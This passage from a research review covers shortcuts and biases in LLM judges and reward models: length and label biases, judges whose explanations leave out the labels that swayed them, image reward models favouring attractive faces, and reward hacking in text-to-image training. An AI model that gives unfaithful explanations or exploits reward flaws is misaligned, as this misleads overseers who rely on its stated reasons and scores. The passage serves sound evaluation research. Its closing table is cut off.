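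The teacher's instructions also influence what it finds. It is instructed to identify a "cognitive bias", and it often supplied a textbook term such as confirmation bias or hindsight bias. When Mistral's output expressed doubt that a pufferfish was fit for public office, the teacher labeled this speciesism. The instructions include length bias as a worked example, and the teacher reported length bias in all three judges, copying the example's definition word for word, so this result is not an independent rediscovery.

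### A judge's explanation as evidence

A judge's explanation may not give the real cause of a mistake. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. They attached irrelevant labels to the responses, such as a date or a description of the author, and then swapped the labels. The shift in the table is the change in how often a judge chose the first response after the swap.

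| Judge | Texts | Labels | Shift (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Creative | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Creative | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Factual | Black or white author | 0 | 25% |

GPT-4o's stated reasons never mentioned the dates that changed its verdicts, while Gemma's often mentioned race, although race made no overall difference to its verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found that judges' explanations didn't mention labels that affected them. The judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment could give only a brief reason, which may explain some of the omissions.

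BiasScope asks the judge to explain further but tells it to focus on "helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, and clarity", which invites reasons that sound respectable. This step increased the number of accepted biases only slightly, from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another.

Judges' explanations can also present a shortcut as a strength. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) padded one of two summaries with redundant text to test whether five small judges would praise the padding as detail. Depending on the judge, 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding, though the paper gives no margins of error. Similarly, the elaboration, information, explanation and educational value biases that BiasScope found in Qwen3-8B could all be descriptions of a preference for longer answers.

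Lai and colleagues use the judge's explanations only to suggest candidate biases, and a candidate counts only if injecting it changes the judge's verdicts. With a neutral control, this test would catch many false explanations. The method can't find a cause that the judge never mentions unless the teacher happens to notice it in the responses.

Other methods don't use explanations. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* uses sparse autoencoders to look for patterns in three judges' verdicts on more than 27,000 pairs, without a list of biases. Xu and colleagues changed the internal activations of three open judges. Adding a direction associated with a bias reproduced biased scores on ordinary responses, and subtracting it restored ordinary scores on biased ones. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. This is direct evidence that the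 bias directions cause biased scores, but the researchers chose the seven types of bias in advance.

### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also built a harder version of JudgeBench, using ten biases they had found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher model wrote ten variants of each of the 620 pairs, and the researchers kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B misjudged in both answer orders. Human reviewers removed 163 pairs in which the two answers agreed, leaving 1,178.

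| Judge | Error rate, JudgeBench | Error rate, JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average error rate rose by 25.9 points to 53.2%, and three of the five judges did worse than chance. (The paper's text says four were at or below chance, and in one place gives 25.9% as the error rate itself.) Biases found in a small open model can therefore help build tests for closed judges, on which the full search would have been too expensive. Length is less likely to explain the increase here, since the new rejected responses were only 8.4% longer than the originals.

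The selection of pairs probably accounts for part of the rise. The benchmark includes only variants that Qwen3-32B got wrong, and pairs that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for others even without an injected bias. A fairer comparison would give the five judges the original versions of the same pairs. Human reviewers checked whether the answers differed, which can't establish that a bias caused the mistakes.

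Retraining gave a smaller benefit. Lai and colleagues injected the biases into the rejected responses of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and trained two judges on the modified dataset with DPO. Error rates on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3% for Mistral and from 21.5% to 20.3% for Llama, whereas training on the unmodified dataset raised them to 20.6% and 23.2%. Mistral's error rate on safety questions still rose from 13.6% to 20.2%.

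No JudgeBench-Pro scores for newer judges appear to have been published. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.4% accuracy on the original JudgeBench, excluding ties. Such a judge would probably do better on JudgeBench-Pro than most of these five, but accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't reliably predict resistance to bias. Zhou and colleagues tested two reward models that were each about 83% accurate before they injected biases. The injected biases overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

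## Shortcuts in models that combine images and text

A multimodal reward model takes an image, a question about it and an answer, and scores the answer. It should give a low score to a fluent answer that describes something the image doesn't show. But it can ignore the image and score the answer by its wording, a shortcut that doesn't exist for text-only models.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this shortcut on three preference datasets. The datasets contain similar questions about images, but their labels come from different sources. GPT-4V labeled the answers in VLFeedback. People corrected a model's errors to create the preferred answers in RLHF-V. The rejected answers in POVID are standard answers with false details inserted. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting each time from InternVL2-8B, an open model that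 reads images and text.

### Removing the image

The first test removes the images before training, so the resulting model's accuracy shows how well wording alone predicts the labels. The second test trains a model normally and removes the images only at test time, which shows how much the trained model relies on them. UNMASK makes a similar distinction between patterns in the data and patterns the model uses.

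The table gives accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| With images | Without images | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, and removing them only at test time lowered it by 2.8 points. The POVID result is the most striking, since the rejected answers in that dataset are wrong only because they don't match the image.

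Figures like these can mislead, since part of any accuracy comes from guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance level c:

share retained = (accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

Without images, a model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK and 85% on MathVerse, two tests of visual reasoning. After the correction for guessing, it kept only 27% and 66%. For the reward models trained with images, the figures also corrected for guessing are 88% on VLFeedback, 98% on POVID and 93% on RLHF-V, so guessing doesn't explain their results.

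The second test still doesn't prove that a model ignores an image when it has one. If the wording and the image each identify the better answer, removing either leaves the model's verdict unchanged. A test can separate their influence only when they favor different answers, which happens more often on unfamiliar data.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Li, Wen and colleagues tested each reward model on the other two datasets as well, this time always with images.

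| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy was 91.4% on familiar data and 68.1% on unfamiliar data. The model trained on POVID made no mistakes on its own dataset but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. Cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 questions to 3,000 lowered accuracy on the other two datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

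To link the errors to the text shortcut, they split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that the text-only models judged correctly and pairs they judged incorrectly. The ordinary reward models were 14.2 to 57.5 points less accurate on the second group, with an average gap of 39.5 points. The ordinary models had therefore learned much the same rules as the text-only models.

Some of that gap would exist even without a shortcut. All models tend to get mislabeled pairs wrong, and the ordinary and text-only models started from the same weights and learned from the same labels. Dividing the pairs in the same way with a second ordinary reward model, trained with a different random seed, could show how large the gap is when both models see the images. The researchers don't report this comparison.

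Reward models with high accuracy on a benchmark can still differ in how well they judge hallucinations, which are descriptions of things an image doesn't contain. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained two reward models to score real captions above altered ones, using different halves of the same set of alterations. The two models tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

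These tests don't require a list of attributes, but they show only which input a model overuses, not which feature of the text it relies on. The text-only models lost little accuracy when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced answer lengths in the test sets, even though length is an obvious candidate for that feature. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and only 31.5% of POVID pairs.

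They read examples from POVID and found a more likely cause. The false details inserted into the rejected answers often had nothing to do with the question, so a model could learn to reject irrelevant description without checking whether it was true. When they slightly changed the two answers in one example, both the ordinary model and the text-only model chose the wrong answer. One example isn't enough to tell how much of POVID's 99.5% this explains. Because the shortcut is in the text, researchers could search these pairs for further features with the methods that Movva and colleagues or UNMASK use on ordinary preference data.

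### Giving more weight to pairs that wording gets wrong

The repair trains two reward models side by side, one with images and one without. The text-only model serves as a detector for the shortcut. Each pair counts towards the training of the main model with the weight

weight = L_text / (L_text + L_main)

where L_text and L_main are the two models' Bradley–Terry losses on that pair. Suppose the main model gives the preferred answer an 80% chance of winning, which is a loss of 0.22. If the text-only model gives it 95%, its loss is 0.05 and the weight is 0.19. If the text-only model gives it only 20%, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.88. The pair that wording gets wrong therefore counts nearly five times as much. A pair that both models find equally hard has a weight of 0.5, which limits the influence of wrong labels. Developers discard the text-only model after training.

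Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

Li, Wen and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to each question from three benchmarks, and GPT-4o graded the choices. The reweighted models did better than the ordinary ones in all nine comparisons. On MM-Vet, selecting answers with the ordinary model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score from 43.4 without selection to 39.9, while selecting with the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

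Like adding ties to preference data, this method can weaken a shortcut that no one has identified. The researchers suggest adapting it to other shortcuts by replacing the text-only model with one that receives only the image or only the background. Someone would still have to decide which part of the input to isolate.

### SpurLens: a search for misleading objects

A model that uses the image can still rely on the wrong part of it. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) looked for objects that lead a model to report a different object, such as a bird feeder that leads it to report a bird. They tested models that answer questions about images, not reward models, but a reward model with the same weakness might score false captions too highly.

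SpurLens searches for cues to one target object at a time:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear in photos of the target. It then removes parts of the target itself and things that are hard to detect, such as sunlight.
2. **Rank.** An object detector looks for each cue in a large set of photos, and SpurLens ranks the photos by the detector's confidence that the cue is there.
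3. **Ask.** The multimodal model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the target is present. It does this for the 50 or 100 photos at each end of the ranking.
4. **Compare.** The gap is the share of "yes" answers with the cue minus the share without it. SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap.

The gap measures the cue's effect on recognition in photos that contain the target, and on false sightings in photos that don't. Llama-3.2, for example, recognized fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported hydrants in street scenes that had none seven times as often as in random images.

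The table gives averages over the object categories in COCO, a large collection of everyday photos. The second column of figures is a baseline explained below.

| Model | Recognition gap, chosen cue (points) | Recognition gap, random rankings (points) | False sightings with cue | False sightings without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 18.1% | 3.8% |
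| LLaVA-v1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.5 | – | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, had the smallest gap here and reported absent objects least often. On a set of ImageNet photos, however, it reported them more often than any of the other four models, 18.8% of the time with the cue and 1.9% without it.

The largest of many gaps will be large even when no cue matters. To measure this effect, Hosseini and colleagues put the photos in random order 16 times, took the largest gap, and averaged it over repeated trials. On COCO, this baseline was more than half as large as the gap for the chosen cue in all four models tested. On HardImageNet, a dataset designed to expose such cues, Qwen2-VL had a gap of 5.9 points against a baseline of 5.3. The averages on COCO are clearly above chance, but any single cue with a gap of 8 or 9 points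 might not be. Testing the chosen cues on new photos, as Wang and colleagues test their attributes on new prompts, would remove this problem.

A more basic objection is that SpurLens compares different photos. Birds at a feeder may be closer to the camera and less hidden by leaves than other birds. If so, a model would recognize them more often even if the feeder had no effect. A counterfactual pair, showing the same photo with and without the feeder, would show whether the feeder itself makes a difference.

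Part of this objection doesn't apply to the false sightings, since there is no target that could be small or hidden. But photos with a feeder also tend to show gardens and trees, and some may contain an unlabeled bird. The researchers excluded three COCO categories because their objects so often go unlabeled.

Human annotators agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present in about 93% of the COCO photos they checked and 89% of the ImageNet photos. For 20 pairs of objects and cues, gaps based on human labels correlated almost perfectly (0.988) with the original ones. These checks confirm that SpurLens sorts most photos correctly, but with either set of labels, the gaps could come from other differences between the photos.

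In an experiment closer to a counterfactual edit, the researchers gave the model each COCO photo without the parts that contained the target. Qwen2-VL still reported the target in 35.3% of the photos with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The surroundings can therefore produce a false answer, although the two groups again consist of different photos.

SpurLens doesn't need a person to list the cues, but GPT-4 proposes them before anyone looks at the photos or the model's mistakes, so it is likely to suggest familiar associations. The search can't find shortcuts that an object detector can't locate, such as lighting or camera angle. Another method, BEE, takes its candidate cues from a classifier's weights instead of from GPT-4.

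Knowing the cue doesn't make the problem easy to fix. Adding a warning about the strongest cue to the question cut Qwen2-VL's false sightings with the cue from 9.5% to 4.8%, but it also lowered recognition without the cue from 91.9% to 88.9%.

### Attractive faces in image reward models

Developers of image generators use another kind of reward model, which scores images on quality and how well they match the prompt. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) investigated whether these models favor attractive faces.

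In the first test, 47 people ranked sets of four faces. They believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real face, even when the instructions asked about image fidelity. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference.

The researchers then used an image editor to change one attribute at a time, such as hair color or age, by varying amounts in 100 celebrity portraits. Making four edits to each portrait for each of 40 attributes produced 16,000 images. The researchers scored these with five reward models trained on human preferences and two controls that they describe as not trained on such data. One control was CLIP, a general model for matching images with text, on which several of the reward models are based. The other was LAION-Aesthetics,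 which predicts how beautiful an image is.

The table shows which attribute's edits correlated most strongly with each model's score.

| Model | Strongest attribute | Correlation | Rank of "attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes | −0.39 | 4th (0.30) |
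| LAION-Aesthetics (control) | Blond hair | 0.37 | Below 5th |
| CLIP (control) | Heavy makeup | −0.33 | Below 5th |

The difference from CLIP suggests that the preference came from training on human choices. The instructions for ImageReward's annotators emphasized fidelity over personal taste, which may explain why ImageReward was less affected. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each image, the correlation disappeared for ImageReward and usually shrank for the others.

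"Attractive" is a less precise attribute than "contains a numbered list." The editor learned it from labels on celebrity photos, so making a face more attractive may also make it younger or smoother, or make the image cleaner. For PickScore, the values for "young" (0.56) and "oval face" (0.55) were nearly as high. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that these edits can't establish attractiveness as the sole cause, so they also tested HPSv3 on two sets of unedited photographs. Attractiveness had a correlation of 0.35 with the model's scores in both sets. The editor therefore can't be the only explanation, but attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores for the unedited photographs.

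Their evidence from optimization is stronger. They adjusted the random noise that an image generator starts from so that HPSv2.1 would score the finished image higher. With the generator PixArt-α and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face," 20 steps raised the average attractiveness of the faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, as measured by a separate model. The reward rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even as the faces matched the prompt less.

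To estimate the effect on leaderboards, the researchers simulated contests using their participants' rankings. When they matched less attractive real photos with more attractive generated faces, the generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real photos were the more attractive ones, they led by only 12 points.

The lead may have been smaller in the second contest because the teams' attractiveness ratings differed by only 10 points out of 100, compared with 34 in the first. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced the ratings used to assign faces to teams. Mannering and colleagues present the result as a possible vulnerability, not as a measurement of existing leaderboards, which also include many images without faces.

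Most of the study relied on attributes named in advance. The 40 attributes, including "attractive", came from the portrait dataset's labels. The data determined which attribute ranked first, but the ranking could not have revealed a preference for a certain background or kind of lighting. The repair also requires a named attribute, because it estimates how much attractiveness adds to the score and subtracts that amount. For HPSv3 and images from one generator, this reduced the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09.

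Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, likewise chose race and gender beforehand. They used reward models to score sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, and to optimize images. After optimization with HPS or ImageReward, a classifier labeled more than 80% of images of Black people as White. Optimization with PickScore raised the share of sexualized images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced gender and ethnicity biases from preference data through image reward models into video generators, again with a fixed list of groups.

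### Few automated searches beyond text

No method published by early December 2026 appears to search image, video or audio reward models for shortcuts without a list of attributes. Researchers have found new failures in these models mostly by looking at what the models reward.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on several rewards. Training on HPS led to oversaturated colors, and every reward they used allowed distorted objects and duplicated limbs. They also collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such a flaw. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, and ImageReward, the best of the eight existing rewards, did so in 68%. An automatic procedure for improving prompts produced a detector that was right 80% of the time, but the procedure needed about 200 images that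 people had already sorted by whether they had the flaw.

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the suspicion that rewards favor clips with little motion. It compared each edited clip with three versions that repeated frames, one of them completely frozen. A reward that combined several standard measures gave its highest score to one of these three versions in 97% of cases, while people preferred the original to the partly slowed versions in 96% to 98% of votes. Two learned reward models gave their highest score to a slowed or frozen version in 80% and 76% of cases. Choosing at random among the four clips would give 75%, so these two figures show little more than that the models fail to detect the problem. However, one component of the second model, which is supposed to rate motion quality, showed a clear bias at 98%.

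For speech, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) audits AI judges for specific acoustic cues, including loudness and length. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) tests whether judges copy labels from reference examples or favor one position in a comparison. It also cites evidence that several audio models keep much of their score without the audio, the same warning sign as in the image tests.

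Automated discovery is further along for image generators. *MineTheGap* (2025) and *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) both search for prompts that make a generator produce biased images, the second without a benchmark assembled by people. Because these searches test the generator's output, they could find a bias that a reward model had encouraged, but they wouldn't trace it to the reward.

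Much of Wang and colleagues' search method for text could also work for images, with an image editor creating the counterfactual pairs. The editing is probably the hardest part, because changing one feature of a picture can easily alter others, as the attractiveness edits may have done.

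## When is a correlation spurious, and when is it useful context?

Every search described so far depends on a judgment that some feature should not affect a score. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, but machine-learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition.

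The statistical definition also doesn't tell developers which correlations to keep. In Bell and Wang's example, large tides coincide with bright nights because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but each helps predict the other.

Most papers instead judge a correlation by its effect on the model. Bell and Wang sort the reasons for calling a correlation spurious into four standards, and a paper can use more than one.

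| Standard | A model should use only correlations that... | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on new data | 44% |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 36% |
| Harm | do no social or ethical harm | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 18% |

In one of their examples, a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognize a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital. This correlation fails all four standards because the token has nothing to do with lungs, it would mislead the model at a new hospital, no doctor would use it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient. In reward models, a correlation often meets some of these standards and fails others.

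### Relevance to the task

Relevance depends on how precisely someone has defined the task. Bell and Wang describe a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, that shows a person holding a fish. Its label is "tench", the species of fish, so only the fish is relevant. If the task were to describe the photograph, the person would be relevant too.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn relevance into a formal requirement. A model f is counterfactually invariant to an attribute if

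f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Here X(z) is the text as it would have been with the attribute set to z and everything else unchanged. The requirement is that a reward model give the same score to both versions in a counterfactual pair. This works well for a film review in which only an actor's name changes.

Someone must still choose the attribute, and the mathematics doesn't help with that choice. Veitch and colleagues consider predicting which product reviews readers will find helpful. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. A model that ignored everything enthusiasm had influenced would also ignore that detail. They therefore call an association "purely spurious" only if the parts of the text that the attribute influences add nothing to the prediction once the attribute and the rest of the text are known. They write that deciding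 whether other associations are spurious is a "problem-specific judgement".

Some counterfactual pairs are also hard to write. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which applies this requirement to reward models, notes the difficulty of turning a response of length 100 into a matching one of length 50. Veitch and colleagues derive checks that need only ordinary data, but the right check depends on how the data came about:

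- If people read the text and then chose the label, and a hidden common cause links the attribute to the label, an invariant model's scores must have the same distribution with and without the attribute.
- If the label came first and shaped the text, the two distributions must match among preferred responses, and separately among rejected ones.

Human comparisons are preference data of the first kind. Singhal and colleagues' synthetic pairs, whose better and worse responses came from different instructions, are closer to the second. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard useful information, and meeting the right one does not guarantee that a model is invariant.

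### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Some features matter only in combination with others. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish these from irrelevant features with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced, in examples that have both the feature and the label.
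- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither.

Removing the name "Spielberg" from the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is unlikely to change its sentiment, and adding the name to another review is unlikely to change that review's sentiment, so a model should ignore it. But even a perfect reader has to use the word "not" when judging whether two sentences contradict each other. Deleting it from a sentence that contradicts another will often remove the contradiction, although adding it to an arbitrary sentence won't reliably create one.

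The same is true of refusals in a reward model. Complying with an unsafe request instead of refusing it makes the response worse, but adding a refusal to an answer about pasta doesn't make it better. A reward model that ignored refusals would therefore be as faulty as one that always rewarded them.

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this definition may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost any feature, so nearly every feature would count as spurious. Their distinction between irrelevant and necessary features is more useful than the score.

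Whether a feature is necessary also affects which test makes sense. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) separates invariance tests, in which an irrelevant change should leave the prediction alone, from sensitivity tests, in which a small change should reverse it. For a necessary feature, an invariance test would penalize correct behavior. The alternative is to keep the feature and change the rest of the text, but that introduces other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested the language model RoBERTa-large on sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the first sentence does not imply the second. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI, the dataset it had trained on, and on 56.2% from HANS, whose sentences also use constructions that are rare in MNLI. Estimates of how far a model relies on shared words therefore depend heavily on the test author's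 choice of sentences.

### Holding up on new data

The most common standard in Bell and Wang's survey has the advantage of being measurable. For example, a classifier that tells cows from camels by the color of the ground will fail on a test set of photographs of cows in the desert.

But no model works on every possible dataset, because for any correlation, some dataset reverses it. Researchers have to decide which new data a model should work on, and Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely specify this. The same feature can count as spurious when the model is tested on photographs from another continent, but not when it is tested on photographs from another city.

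Preference datasets are unusually prone to this problem. Movva and colleagues found that refusing loses votes on LMArena, but in the safety part of RewardBench 2, refusing indicates the right answer. The preference in either dataset therefore seems not to generalize when judged against the other.

A correlation can also hold everywhere and still be a shortcut. If annotators in every project slightly favor longer answers, a reward for length will pass each new test they label. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the link between an answer's real qualities and its reward would stay the same if other people labeled the data, while links with spurious features might change. Because a spurious link might also stay the same, stability alone doesn't identify a real quality.

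Their training method, Crome, therefore uses a language model to name the qualities that should count, such as factuality and relevance. It then creates versions of answers that are better or worse on each quality. Crome needs a list of good qualities rather than a list of shortcuts, and it defines anything missing from that list as spurious.

### Likeness to human reasoning

People recognize objects mostly by shape, while many image classifiers rely on texture, such as an animal's fur. Comparing the classifiers with people reveals this weakness, which ordinary test accuracy can hide. The comparison is less helpful where people are biased themselves. Mannering and colleagues' participants tended to favor attractive faces even when asked about fidelity, so a reward model with the same bias would match human judgments. Bell and Wang add that people differ between cultures and that developers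 often want systems to do better than people.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues for a much stricter rule, that no single simple feature should carry information about the label in a language-understanding task. With two labels, each should have a probability of 50% given any one word. The rule is based on how a competent reader would judge a film review, which wouldn't be by the word "amazing" alone, since that word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence.

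Real datasets almost inevitably break this rule. Suppose annotators start from balanced examples, but when an example pairs a certain word with one of the two labels, they discard it with probability r. Given that word, the other label then has probability 1/(2 − r), which is 67% when r is 0.5. Collecting more data the same way doesn't change this imbalance, but makes it easier to detect.

The rule is better suited to testing reading comprehension than to a working product. Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on the word "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately.

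Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the rule treats very different correlations alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense.

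A feature can also matter without predicting the label by itself. Suppose half the positive reviews read "was great" and half "wasn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split between "was disappointing" and "wasn't great". Statistics on single features would miss the effect of "great" because the word is equally common in positive and negative reviews, even though swapping it with "disappointing" reverses every label.

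Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. Spangher and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They planted a meaningless token in texts so that it correlated with the label, then tested a criterion that secretly tracked the token. Over all the texts, it predicted the label with an AUC of 0.70. Within groups of texts matched on the token, its AUC fell to 0.50, which is chance, while that of a genuine quality criterion stayed at 0.59. But their statistical tests flagged only 6 of 68 criteria they already considered spurious. It took a separate review of what each criterion measures to identify the rest.

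### Harm, and features that are enough on their own

A correlation can be real and stable but still harmful. Many abusive comments online mention minority groups, so a toxicity detector can gain accuracy by treating such mentions as a warning sign. It will then also flag harmless comments by and about those groups. *UNMASK* found both of its classifiers doing this.

Whether a correlation is spurious and whether it is harmful are separate questions. In a popular dataset of celebrity portraits, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so classifiers learn to use gender to predict hair color. Researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, but Bell and Wang doubt that it does much harm. They also point out that no dataset can determine whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect who holds the job now or who could hold it.

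*Spurious Features Everywhere*, by Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, uses "harmful" in a narrower, technical sense. A feature is correlated with a class if the two often occur together but the feature doesn't imply the class. It becomes spurious when a classifier associates it with the class, and harmful when it alone is enough to make the classifier predict the class. For example, bird feeders are fully visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and four classifiers labeled photographs of feeders with no hummingbird as "hummingbird". The researchers found 322 spurious features in 230 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with two people checking the candidates.

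This test allows for useful context, since people also become more confident that a bird is a hummingbird when they see a feeder. It works less well for reward models. Suppose invented quotations add 1.2 points to an answer's reward. An answer that is otherwise 3 points worse than its rival would still have only a 14% chance of winning. But the quotations would raise an equally good answer's chance from 50% to 77%, and training will amplify that advantage even though the quotations were never enough on their own.

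### Rewards that ignore the question

Another criterion is whether the preference depends on the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) divides the causes of a preference into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and both responses, and artifacts, which depend on the responses alone. To look for artifacts, a researcher can keep two responses and replace their prompt with one from another example. If one response uses bold type and the reward model still clearly prefers it, that preference can't come from how well the response answers the question.

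Mixing prompts and responses from different examples builds the same idea into training. A response written for the prompt is labeled better than one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts are labeled a tie. This raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2% without anyone naming an artifact.

The criterion can flag a legitimate preference as spurious or miss a spurious one. Insults make a response worse whatever the user asked, but the criterion treats two off-topic responses as tied even if only one is insulting. A reward can also depend on the prompt for no good reason. In Wang and colleagues' tests, for instance, triple spaces raised the reward on some topics and lowered it on others.

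### A worked example: lists that help on some questions

In an invented example, people compare 1,000 pairs of responses with the same content, one written as a list and the other as prose. In 400 pairs the prompt is a how-to question, and people choose the list 80% of the time. In the other 600 the prompt is a request for an opinion or comfort, and they choose the list 30% of the time. Overall, people choose the list in 320 + 180 = 500 pairs, or half, so on average they seem not to care about layout.

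Three reward models score these pairs. The first ignores layout. The second learned from data in which 80% of the prompts were how-to questions, so lists won 70% of the time, and it adds ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 points to every list. The third learned a separate bonus for each kind of prompt.

| Reward model | Bonus for lists, how-to | Bonus for lists, other | Average bonus | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
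| Ignores layout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% (guessing) |
| Same bonus everywhere | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.85 | 50% |
| Bonus depends on the prompt | +1.39 | −0.85 | +0.05 | 74% |

An audit of the average bonus for lists would correctly flag the model that gives the same bonus everywhere. But it could hardly distinguish the other two, although one of them agrees with people far more often. Forcing that model to ignore lists would lower its agreement from 74% to 50%. A useful test therefore has to specify the kind of prompt and what stays fixed, because asking whether the reward model favors lists is too broad.

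*One Bias After Another* applies this reasoning to length. The goal is for length to make no difference when correctness stays the same, even if it still has an effect overall. The researchers took correct answers to math problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477. An older reward model chose the correct answer over a wrong one more often when the correct one was long. Several newer models chose it less often when it was long, because training them on data selected to remove the overall preference for length had produced the opposite bias.

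The correct effect can change sign, as it does with expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" should make a correct answer slightly worse and a wrong answer slightly better, so a perfect reward model could show no average effect across correct and wrong answers. All five reward models in the study scored wrong answers higher without the expression of doubt.

### The criteria applied to five findings

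In the table, "context" means the criterion supports keeping the preference, and "spurious" means the criterion supports removing it. Several of these verdicts are debatable.

| Preference | Relevance | Prompt-dependence | New data | Human-likeness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
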